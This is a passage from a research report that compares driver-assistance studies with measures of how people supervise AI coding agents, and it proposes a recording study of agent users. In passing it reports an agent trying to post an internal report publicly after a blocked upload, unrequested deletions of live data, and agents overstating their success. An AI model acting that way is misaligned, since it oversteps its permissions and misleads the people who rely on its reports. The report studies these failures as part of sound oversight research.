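| Other roads | 200,000 | 170,000 | 85% |

If the whole fleet's telemetry showed 85 million assisted miles on other roads, the true figure would be about 100 million. Researchers would have to correct the figure for each type of road separately, because cars probably lose their connection more often in some places than in others.

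The third step also helps correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who decline. If telemetry shows that participants use the system for 45 percent of their miles and those who declined use it for 30 percent, the laboratory can measure the bias and give more weight to participants who resemble those who declined. None of the volunteer studies of Autopilot could do this.

A sample of 300 cars would probably contain no more than one major collision, so checking for missing crashes requires another source. Researchers could compare telemetry with police and insurance records for the whole fleet, and use the overlap to estimate the total:

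**estimated crashes = crashes in telemetry × crashes in outside records ÷ crashes in both**

With 300 crashes in the telemetry, 200 in the outside records and 150 in both, the estimated total is 400, so the telemetry captured three-quarters. The formula assumes that the two sources miss crashes independently. A violent crash is more likely to be reported to the police and more likely to destroy the antenna, so researchers should estimate the total separately for each level of severity. For crashes missing from the telemetry, they would need the car's onboard records to find out whether the system was on.

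The recordings would be most useful for checking claims about drivers' attention. Suppose annotators find 2,000 glances away from the road that last more than two seconds with the system on, and the car issued a reminder during 200 of them. If reminders fall by half across the fleet after a software change, the manufacturer might report that drivers have become more attentive. The laboratory could check this against video of the same drivers after the change. If they still take as many long glances but the car now responds to only 100 of them, reminders fell because the software became more lenient.

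## Which driving measures have a counterpart in the use of software agents

Like drivers with assistance systems, people who use software agents hand over part of a task, supervise it to varying degrees, and sometimes take it back. A software agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most of the evidence on their use comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools keep detailed logs.

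Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add refunds to a shop's website. The agent works for 12 minutes, reading the existing code, editing four files and running some tests. She watches for the first minute and then answers email. The agent stops once to ask whether refunds need a manager's approval. Later she looks back, sees that it is editing the wrong file, interrupts it and types a correction. When it finishes, she reads the changes, rewrites one by hand and accepts the rest.

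Each driving measure has a rough counterpart in the use of software agents. Researchers have published data on most of the observables in the table, but the pairings with driving measures are inferences made for this report.

| Driving measure | Nearest observable | Basis for the observable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles | The agent's share of the code, decisions or estimated hours of work | Published measures, except the share of hours |
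| Operating conditions | The tasks and actions for which people let the agent work alone | Inferred from published data on permissions |
| Glances | Where the person looks while the agent works and while checking the result | Published measures |
| Driver-initiated disengagement | The person interrupts the agent or does the next step herself | Published measures |
| System-initiated disengagement | The agent stops to ask a question | Published measures |
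| Attention reminder | A request to approve the agent's next action | Inferred from published data on approvals |
| Near-crash | A harmful action that someone stops or reverses in time | Inferred, partly from a published severity scale |

### Work has no miles

Work done with software agents has no unit like the mile, which is the same length whether the driver or the car is steering. Researchers have therefore counted several different things.

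One possible counterpart is the share of lines of code that an agent writes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. The tool records whether a person or an agent wrote each line that enters the project. Agents wrote 55 percent of these lines on average, but few sessions were close to the average. The agent wrote more than 99 percent of the lines in 41 percent of sessions and none in 25 percent.

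Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because a one-line correction can take a day to find and an agent can produce a thousand routine lines in minutes. People also discard much of what agents write, and only 59 percent of it survived into the finished code. Driving researchers never had to choose between counting all the work done and counting only the work kept, because drivers cannot discard assisted miles they have already driven.

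Researchers can also count decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. An AI model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A driver using Level 2 assistance likewise chooses the destination while the car handles the steering, but the share of miles driven with assistance doesn't measure that choice.

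In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of people's AI output came from OpenAI's agent, Codex, and how much from its chatbot, ChatGPT. They measured output in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

| What is counted | Agent's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code that enter a project | 55% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Decisions about what to do | About 30% | Anthropic |
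| Decisions about how to do it | About 80% | Anthropic |
| AI output, individual users | 16.5% | Johnston and colleagues |
| AI output, users in organisations | 63.3% | Johnston and colleagues |
| AI output, OpenAI staff | 99.8% | Johnston and colleagues |

Even within one group, the share depends on whether it counts users or output. Fewer than 1 percent of the individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but they accounted for 16.5 percent of the group's output. All the shares in the table also leave out work that people did without opening an AI tool, so they resemble a share of miles that counts only the trips on which a driver used assistance or at least considered it.

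The nearest thing to a mile may be the time a skilled person would need for the same task. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tests this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a model estimate the human hours behind each transcript. From such estimates, researchers could calculate a share:

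**agent's share of work = estimated hours for the agent's tasks ÷ (those hours + hours worked by hand)**

If an agent completes work estimated to take a person six hours, and the programmer does four hours by hand, the agent's share is 60 percent. But in a check of only 34 cases, METR's estimates typically differed from people's own by a factor of two to three. If the six-hour estimate is off by a factor of two, the agent's share is either 43 percent (three hours) or 75 percent (12 hours).

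Agents can also lead people to take on extra work, as Autopilot may lead them to drive further. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one METR staff member, about 47 percent of the estimated hours went to things that person would not have done without AI. The agent's share of the work can therefore rise even when the person does as much by hand as before.

### Operating conditions without a map

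A carmaker can specify the roads and speeds for which it designed a system, but people may learn that a task was unsuitable for an agent only after the agent has attempted it. Researchers can more easily observe what people permit agents to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, were broad enough to permit almost anything.

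Such rules show where an agent is allowed to act, but not where it works well. In many Level 2 cars, the system's availability has the same limitation. The denominator, which is all the driving where the system was available, has no counterpart in agent logs. A car's recorder can note that a driver steered by hand on a motorway where the system was available, but an agent's log doesn't include the tasks a person did without it.

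Drivers mostly used assistance less when conditions were demanding, but people may give software agents more independence on harder tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more independence. The figures come from a model that judged single actions and tended to overestimate human involvement.

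### What Anthropic found in February 2026

Those figures on human involvement describe agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The study's best evidence on supervision comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The study divides each session into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so the length of a turn is comparable to that of an uninterrupted stretch of assisted driving.

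The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed much less than the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Independent recordings in SWE-chat show a broadly similar pattern, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

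The long turns lengthened steadily and did not jump with each new model. Anthropic infers that the existing models could handle more independence than people were giving them. That is plausible, but only one turn in a thousand is this long, so the trend can reflect the habits of a few heavy users. Turn duration is also closer to driving time than to distance. If a new model works twice as fast, the same task takes half as long, although the user has delegated just as much.

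At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40 percent. This measure is like the share of trips in which drivers use an assistance system, because it counts a five-minute session the same as a five-hour one.

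The increase is consistent with growing trust, but it may partly reflect which users stayed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare each person's early sessions with their later ones, as they would in a study of drivers.

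Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic suggests that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It accepts that harder tasks could also explain the increase.

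Whether experienced users interrupt more often can depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per minute. Suppose a newcomer's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two. At the per-turn rates Anthropic found, the newcomer interrupts five times in 100 minutes of agent work and the experienced user 4.5 times. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often per turn but slightly less often per minute. Anthropic does not publish the rate per minute.

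Like a carmaker with fleet telemetry, Anthropic studies its own product and decides what to publish. It earns money when people delegate more, and it used the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Its own model classified the sessions, and staff could not check the underlying records by hand because of privacy rules. Anthropic is open about these limits, but outsiders cannot recode the data as the Volvo researchers did with their video.

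A high share of automatic approval also no longer shows that people chose to let the agent run. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode that approves actions automatically unless a software check classifies them as risky. Virginia Tech's 74 percent had a similar problem, because it included steering assistance that could come on by itself.

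### Interruptions, questions and later corrections

People interrupt agents for many of the same reasons that drivers end assistance. In 32 percent of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, users supplied missing information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14 percent, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which resembles a driver taking over to leave the highway.

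A driver who ends the assistance has to drive by hand, whereas a programmer who interrupts an agent often just gives it a new instruction. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) define measures that capture this difference in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause and override. In a hypothetical 20-step task that illustrates the measures, the agent takes the first eight steps, the person the next two, the agent the next seven, and the person the last three.

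| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2 interventions ÷ 20 steps | 0.10 |
| Intensity | 5 human steps ÷ 15 agent steps | 0.33 |
| Position, from 0 (start) to 1 (end) | Average place of the human steps ÷ 20 | 0.76 |
| Handback rate | 1 intervention followed by agent steps ÷ 2 interventions | 0.50 |

The handback rate would be useful in cars too, since it distinguishes a brief correction from the end of assisted driving. Huq and colleagues used these measures to sort 20 people into four styles, from rarely intervening to taking over late and finishing the task themselves. They chose the number of groups, which average only five people each.

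Some ways of sharing work with a software agent have no equivalent in driving. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes people completing one of a design agent's pending subtasks while the agent worked on another, but a driver and a car cannot cover different stretches of a trip at the same time.

An agent stopping to ask a question resembles a system-initiated disengagement, but often has a different cause. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12 percent were requests for missing passwords or access, which are closer to a car reaching the limits of its operating conditions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

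Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but in SWE-chat, users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent. The populations differ, and the definitions may too. Baumann and colleagues give a special function for asking questions as an example of such stops, and a count of its uses would miss questions asked in an ordinary reply. Neither order is reliable until researchers apply one definition to both sets of data.

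In SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent, for example by reporting that a feature still didn't work. A study that counted only interruptions would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the occasions on which users stepped in. Reviewing finished work and sending it back is normal with agents but impossible in driving. The 46 percent figure may be too low, since the logging tool does not save a session if the user abandons all of its output.

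### Approval requests as attention reminders

When an agent asks a user to approve an action, she must respond before it continues, and she can learn to respond without thinking. Anthropic reports that people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

A perfectly careful person would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent of the requested actions were harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate does not prove inattention. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

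The decline resembles what happened with Tesla's reminders, which drivers learned to end by nudging the wheel. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

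Response times to a car's attention reminders also can't be compared with response times to an agent's approval requests. A reminder tests whether the driver is attentive, and the car keeps moving even if the driver ignores it. An agent that needs approval waits for the user's decision, and a user who takes ten minutes to answer may have been at lunch or may have spent the time reading the command.

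### When looking away is the intended use

Researchers can measure where agent users look, but they cannot assume that looking away is a lapse. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) surveyed 16 regular users, 15 of whom said they switched to other work while an agent ran. Ten said they watched its progress at least some of the time. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely monitored running agents. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run, and most of the oversight they described took place afterwards.

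Some agents are designed to work without anyone watching. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on the servers of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and submitted the results for review. It is the largest of these collections, but its logs cannot show how carefully anyone read the results.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured watching more directly, from screen recordings of ten experienced developers. They coded every moment as one of 14 activities, with separate codes for monitoring the agent while it worked and reviewing its changes afterwards. One developer monitored the agent for 38 percent of the session and passed only 31 of 136 tests. Another monitored it for 12 percent and passed 112, but could not explain the solution. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show why time spent watching is not a measure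 of success or understanding. Qiao and colleagues also warn that an open window does not prove anyone is looking at it.

Eye-tracking can solve that problem, but not the harder one of telling whether the person is checking properly. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites earlier studies in which programmers paid less attention to AI suggestions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people eye-tracking glasses and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the visible tests did not reveal. People found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 65 of the 71, they had made at least one check beyond the required test, but often one that could not have exposed the mistake. People rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 answers that missed the mistake and included a rating.

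Across all participants, those who fixed the mistake made fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot), at 147 a minute against 167 for those who didn't. This difference reversed within individuals, as the 16 people who fixed one mistake and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute when they succeeded. Time was a better guide, since people spent 10.8 minutes on mistakes they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, although part of the extra time must have gone on repairs.

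MIT suggested that Autopilot's frequent failures kept drivers alert, and one result with a software agent is similar. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent had failed visibly in the task just before, but only one of 11 when it had completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can make people relax.

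The two-second threshold for dangerous glances has no counterpart in the use of software agents. The person needs to look at the right part of the work before its consequences become hard to reverse. Tools for recording this are appearing. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a programmer has viewed.

### Several agents at once

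A driver supervises one car, so an hour of assisted driving needs at most an hour of supervision, but one person can run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, while the median employee ran 2.5 hours. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never had two agents working at once during the week studied. OpenAI, like Anthropic, was studying its own product, and its staff had unlimited use of it.

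When someone runs several agents at once, the share of time each agent is watched can differ from the share of time the person spends watching. Suppose she runs four agents for an hour and watches each for ten minutes. She has watched each agent for 17 percent of its running time but has spent 67 percent of her hour watching agents. Reporting only the first figure would make a busy supervisor seem negligent. METR avoids a related error by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting a window once if the person typed anything in it, however many agents were running.

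Running several agents in parallel also creates a kind of inattention that single-car studies never had to measure. Someone may be watching one agent closely while another waits for an answer or makes a mistake. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), ten of 14 people arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance. They still missed updates when they turned away, and small windows hid details.

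### Near-crashes that someone can undo

An agent at Anthropic could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website, but an automatic check blocked it. The incident is a fair counterpart to a near-crash, with the check acting somewhat like automatic emergency braking.

Anthropic counted serious cases with a procedure similar to Virginia Tech's triggers. Software flagged suspicious sessions, and a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, and deleting records from a live database scored 7. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check involved harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested.

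These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with ten serious cases in each group. If the software flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, serious cases would make up 6.3 and 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions, even though the two methods were equally safe. To allow a comparison of harm rates, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions of each kind, just as comparing crash rates requires the number of miles driven.

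Severity also depends on whether someone can reverse the action. When Anthropic used its model to classify almost a million agent actions, only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, were labeled irreversible. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, so many errors that look in a log like the equivalent of a car crash take only a few minutes to fix.

However, people can undo only the faults they notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 20,574 sessions to study conflicts between what developers wanted and what agents did, but these records are less likely to show a fault that the developer overlooked. Baumann and colleagues looked for such faults with software that scans code for security weaknesses. The scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines where agents had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had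 written all of it. People may give agents different kinds of code to write, so this comparison has the same problem as comparing driving on motorways with driving on town streets.

A software weakness of this kind may do no harm for months, or ever. A researcher tracing a software failure might have to look back through a year of changes by several people and agents, rather than the five or 30 seconds before a car crash.

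## How a naturalistic study of agent users could be run

Nobody appears to have recorded agent users for months at their ordinary work, across all the products they use. The protocol proposed below for such a study is based partly on driving research and on studies in which people let researchers record their phone and computer use. Its numbers are starting points that a pilot would have to test.

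### Sixty people for fourteen weeks

Researchers would recruit 60 people who already have an agent available at work, about half of them programmers. Participants would keep their usual tools, tasks and settings. Advertising in online forums would attract enthusiasts, as it did for the Autopilot studies, so researchers would invite people at random from staff lists and reserve a third of the places for those who rarely use their agent.

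Early tests of cruise control used a period with the system off as the baseline. METR (2026) tried something similar with 57 programmers, randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without AI. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand, and one participant finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds people up.

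The baseline should therefore be each person's ordinary agent use before recruitment. Participants would share the agent logs they already have from the preceding weeks. A baseline that starts after enrolment is weaker because installing a logger reminds people that someone is watching them, as *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) points out about its own baseline period.

Recording would then run for 14 weeks. Researchers would analyse the first two weeks separately, because volunteers would still be getting used to being recorded. Volunteers could also work without agents on one randomly chosen day every two weeks, much as the Utah drivers drove without assistance once a week. People can postpone a task more easily than a commute, so researchers would have to check which tasks volunteers put off on those days.

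### Five records on one clock

The company that makes an agent can log what people type and what the agent does. Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover only its own models, that it cannot reliably link the requests from other companies' agents into sessions, and that people may review an agent's work later without Anthropic knowing. Recording on the participant's own computer would fill many of these gaps.

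| Record | Contents | What it adds to a maker's log |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from every agent | Instructions, actions, questions, interruptions | Use of rival products, including at the same time |
| Computer activity | The window in front, and when the person types or moves the mouse | Work without an agent, and absences |
| Screenshots every five seconds | Whatever is on the screen | What the person did while waiting, and how she checked the result |
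| Gaze, for volunteers | The window the person is looking at | Whether she was looking at an open window |
| Short interviews | Her account of selected moments | Why she stepped in or left the agent alone |

This is a manageable amount of data. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) describes 145 people whose phones took a screenshot every five seconds of use for a year, producing 111 million images. At that rate, 60 people working 40 hours a week for 14 weeks would produce about 24 million. Baumann and colleagues already obtain logs from eight coding agents through one tool.

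The recorder would timestamp everything with the computer's clock, as MIT's recorder did in cars. Agents that run on remote servers use other clocks, so the recorder would start a harmless test task each day to measure the difference between the clocks. It should also send a signal every five minutes, because without one researchers could mistake a broken recorder for a participant's day off. *How we browse* (Lut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used such a signal to check that participants had not disabled a browser logger.

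Researchers could track gaze with the webcam tool that Albarazi and colleagues built, which saves no camera video. It calibrates on nine points and measures its error on five others. Its accuracy for single lines of code during natural reading is still unknown, so they should use it only to tell which window someone is looking at.

In a weekly 15-minute interview, a researcher would show the participant two or three recent moments and ask what she had noticed and why she acted. The researcher shouldn't rely on her estimate of how long she used an agent, because in the browsing study, 81 percent of participants overestimated their time online, by an average of 4.5 hours a day. The researcher should also ask her to explain both how she worked and what the finished result does. Qiao and colleagues grade these explanations separately, because someone can explain the process well without understanding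 the product.

The recorder should not display anything that helps users manage their agents, because that would change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. *ParallelPilot* tested planning and logging tools with a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In short trials, 16 people completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate with these tools and supervised about one more agent at peak.

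### Which moments to annotate

Researchers can calculate running times and count interruptions from the complete logs. To study behaviour, annotators would examine four kinds of moment.

| Moment | How researchers find it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working | Agent logs | 20 two-minute epochs per person |
| Agent available but unused | Activity record and a list of suitable tasks | 20 two-minute epochs per person |
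| Handover | Start or end of a stretch of agent work | 30 per person, from one minute before to four minutes after |
| Harmful or nearly harmful event | Triggers and participants' reports | All of them |

The first three samples add up to 230 hours of recordings, somewhat more than UDRIVE's annotators coded for drivers' other activities.

No signal shows that an agent was available but unused, so this category needs a rule. Time would count if the person had a suitable product installed, her employer allowed its use on that material, and at least five panel members had given that kind of task to an agent before the study. Researchers should fix the list of tasks at the start. If the list grew as people became more ambitious, more time would count as available, and willingness to use agents could seem to fall while use was rising.

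Triggers that flag possible harm would include a restored file, a reversed change, and a command blocked by a security check. Participants could also press a button to report an incident, as drivers could in the 100-Car study. Neither method finds faults that everyone missed, so an outside expert should review about 300 randomly chosen pieces of accepted work several weeks later.

Annotators also have to look at what users do before and after an agent runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that developers' oversight starts with configuration and planning and continues through later checks. If someone spends an hour planning an agent's tasks, two hours watching it and three hours checking its work, recordings limited to the time it was running would contain only a third of her supervision.

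### The annotation guide

Like Qiao and colleagues, annotators would give every moment exactly one activity label and separately count brief events, such as rejecting a change. The annotation guide should also state what each label excludes.

| Label | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Reading or scrolling through the agent's activity while it works | Leaving its window open on a second screen |
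| Checking | Testing, comparing or reading the result herself | Asking the agent to check its own work |
| Other work | Any task that does not involve the agent | Waiting with no visible activity |
| Unclear | Looking at material that could serve several purposes | Time with other evidence of its purpose |

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) also labels cases where a user goes back to an earlier point in the conversation with the agent. This label is worth adopting because a user who goes back after the agent has finished has rejected some of its work, and a count of interruptions would not include that.

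Two people would independently code all of the harmful or nearly harmful events and 20 percent of the routine epochs. Qiao and colleagues also double-coded 20 percent of their video, and reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. They had first refined their definitions on other recordings, and a new study would need to do the same. Annotators should not know which week a recording comes from, because they may expect people to become careless over time. They should also repeat the agreement test every month, because the way they apply the definitions can drift.

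Software could eventually do some of the labelling. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) coded screen recordings by hand and then used the codebook to build an automatic logger. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) used AI to label 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, but the AI's labels did not fully match human ones. Comparing such software's labels with those of the double-coded epochs would show how often it is wrong.

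### Who ended a stretch of agent work

Anthropic's rule for when a turn ends is a good start, but a study with several products also needs rules for failures and ambiguous cases. Annotators would apply the first of these that fits:

1. If two possible causes are closer together than the clocks can separate, the ending is *unclear*.
2. If the person stopped the agent, closed it or took over the task before it had finished, the *person* ended the stretch.
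3. If the agent asked a question or requested permission and then waited, the *agent* ended it.
4. If the agent reported that it had finished, the stretch was *completed*, even if the result was wrong.
5. If a crash, a lost connection or a usage limit stopped the work, the cause was *external*.
6. Anything else is *unclear*.

The reason a stretch ended goes in a separate column, as does whether the agent resumed the same task within ten minutes. A stretch continues if the person types a further instruction and the agent carries on, or if a security check blocks one action and the agent tries another.

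Suppose an agent starts at 10:00, asks a question at 10:06 and gets an answer at 10:17. The agent ended a six-minute stretch of work by asking, and the 11 minutes of waiting do not count. Otherwise, people who answered slowly would seem to delegate more.

The keyboard record also helps distinguish people's messages from agents'. Some people have one agent start and instruct others, and METR warns that its messages can look like a person's in the transcripts. If nobody typed or spoke to the computer when a message was sent, it probably came from an agent.

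### One invented week

A participant works for 40 hours. She could use an agent in 25 of them, and she has at least one running in 10. For four of those 10 hours she has two running at once, which makes 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14 agent-hours.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ÷ 40 | 25% | For how much of her working time was an agent running? |
| 10 ÷ 25 | 40% | When she could use an agent, how much of the time did she? |
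| 14 ÷ 40 | 35% | How much agent activity was there for each hour she worked? |

The first two figures correspond to a share of all miles and a share of available miles. The second depends on the annotators' judgement. If they decided she could have used an agent for only 20 hours, it would rise to 50 percent. The third indicates how much there was to supervise, but it isn't a true share, because four agents running all week would give 400 percent.

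Her average number of agents running at once is her agent-hours divided by the hours with any agent running, or 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4. METR calculated this average for seven of its staff and found a range of 1.05 to 2.32. Overlap may be common among heavy users. The 14 people interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, all chosen for their experience with parallel agents, estimated that they did 45 percent of their coding with agents in parallel, most often with three sessions.

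Suppose the two agents came from different companies, one ran for eight hours and the other for six, and both were running at once for four hours. At least one agent was then running for 10 hours, or 25 percent of her 40-hour work week. Each company could report its own total accurately, but anyone who added the totals would get 14 hours and might conclude that the share was 35 percent. Finding the overlap requires a shared clock, and neither company knows how many hours she worked.

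None of the three figures measures how much of her work the agents did, since a faster model would lower all three for the same work. Researchers should report the number and type of tasks alongside the hours.

### People who know about the recorder

Being studied can change how people behave, but the evidence doesn't show clearly by how much. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found at least some statistically significant evidence of a change in 12 of 19 studies, nearly all from the health sciences. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies in which an average of 15 percent of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 23 percent). That figure would exclude anyone who changed without noticing,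 and the studies had a high risk of bias.

If the panel usually watched their agents for 20 percent of the running time, and 15 percent of them raised that to 40 percent during the study, the average would rise only to 23 percent. It would rise further if the reaction were larger or more widespread. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a programmer describes usually going on social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished, but being more conscientious during METR's study.

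Giving participants time to get used to being observed can partly help. Herath and colleagues found six studies in which participants became more comfortable or less reactive with longer exposure. But stable behavior is weak evidence that participants have adjusted. In the browsing study, the behavior of the 31 participants did not change significantly over 14 days, which could mean that the logger had no effect or that they remained aware of it throughout.

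*Somebody's Watching Me* (Toth and Trifonova, 2021) describes a better test. An app recorded 25 people's phone use and also retrieved the phone's own log from before installation. The average app session became shorter during the first seven days of tracking, but the number of sessions a day did not change. The proposed study could make the same comparison with old agent logs, to see whether people started answering agents' questions faster on the day the recorder was installed. Researchers still could not tell whether people also began to watch more closely, because there would be no earlier screenshots.

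Two further precautions would take little effort. Herath and colleagues report that people react most when they know the hypothesis, so researchers could describe the study as one of how people work with software and, if an ethics committee agrees, wait until the end to explain that they were interested in supervision. They should also give participants and managers no feedback during the 14 weeks, because feedback can turn data collection into an intervention, as in the driving programmes that Carsten and colleagues describe.

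### Employers, colleagues and consent

An employee can agree to have her own behaviour recorded, but she usually can't give permission to share her employer's code or customer files. The simplest solution is to start with freelancers and public software projects. Baumann and colleagues use only public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions and whose licences allow redistribution. They remove names, email addresses and passwords before releasing anything. *AgentLogs* covers 40,565 public projects, but its researchers did not ask developers to opt in. Skipping that step makes the collection larger and less selective, but it would be indefensible if the data were screenshots of someone's working day.

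To include private companies, researchers could copy L3Pilot, in which carmakers kept the original recordings and put only summary figures in the joint database. The screenshots would stay on the employer's computers, where approved annotators would label them, and only the labels and times would leave. Managers should not have access to the recordings or learn who took part, because employees who fear for their jobs cannot freely refuse. The drawback is that outsiders could not check the labels.

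Colleagues and customers whose messages appear on a participant's screen have not consented to being recorded. SHRP 2 had the same problem with people who borrowed participants' cars. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), participants could pause the recording at any time and delete images before any analysis. Software on their own machines also searched each screenshot for words linked to sensitive subjects, such as health or finance, and did not save the screenshots that contained them. A keyword filter will miss bad news that a colleague shares in ordinary language, so for email and chat programs the recorder should by default save only the program's name, not a screenshot.

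The consent form also has to cover AI used in the analysis. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), participants chose which screenshots to upload and agreed to let OpenAI's models analyse them. In a study of agents, the same approach could mean sending recordings of one company's agent to a competitor. Running the models on a university's servers, as *Behavior Latticing* did, avoids this.

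Researchers may lose little data overall by letting people delete recordings. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) reports that none of 80 participants removed more than 5 percent of two months of browsing history, and most removed nothing. But people might want to delete recordings of embarrassing mistakes with an agent, and a small fraction of the recordings could contain most of the harmful events. The recorder should keep the time and length of each deletion, but not the deleted content, so that researchers can see whether deletions cluster around handovers.

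### Updates and rare harms

Agents and users' habits can change a great deal in 14 weeks. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent within eight months. Holding back updates would make the analysis easier, but participants would no longer be using their usual tools. The recorder should log each product's version and settings every day, and half the panel should start eight weeks after the other half. If both halves change on the date of an update, the product is the likely cause, whereas experience is more likely if each half changes in the same week of its own participation, such as the fifth.

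Serious harm would be harder to measure. If each person ran an agent for ten hours a week, the panel would produce 8,400 hours of agent use. A type of accident that happens on average once in 10,000 hours would have a 43 percent chance of not occurring during the study. If none occurred, the study could, by the rule of three, rule out only rates above about one in 2,800 hours with 95 percent confidence.

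The panel is large enough to capture more common failures. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions. At five sessions per person per working day, the panel would encounter about 380 such cases, enough to study how often people notice. For rarer harms, researchers would have to search much larger collections such as *AgentLogs* and use the panel to estimate what is missing from the logs, as the instrumented subsample proposed for cars would do. This correction would apply only to similar agents and tasks.

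### Questions that need another method

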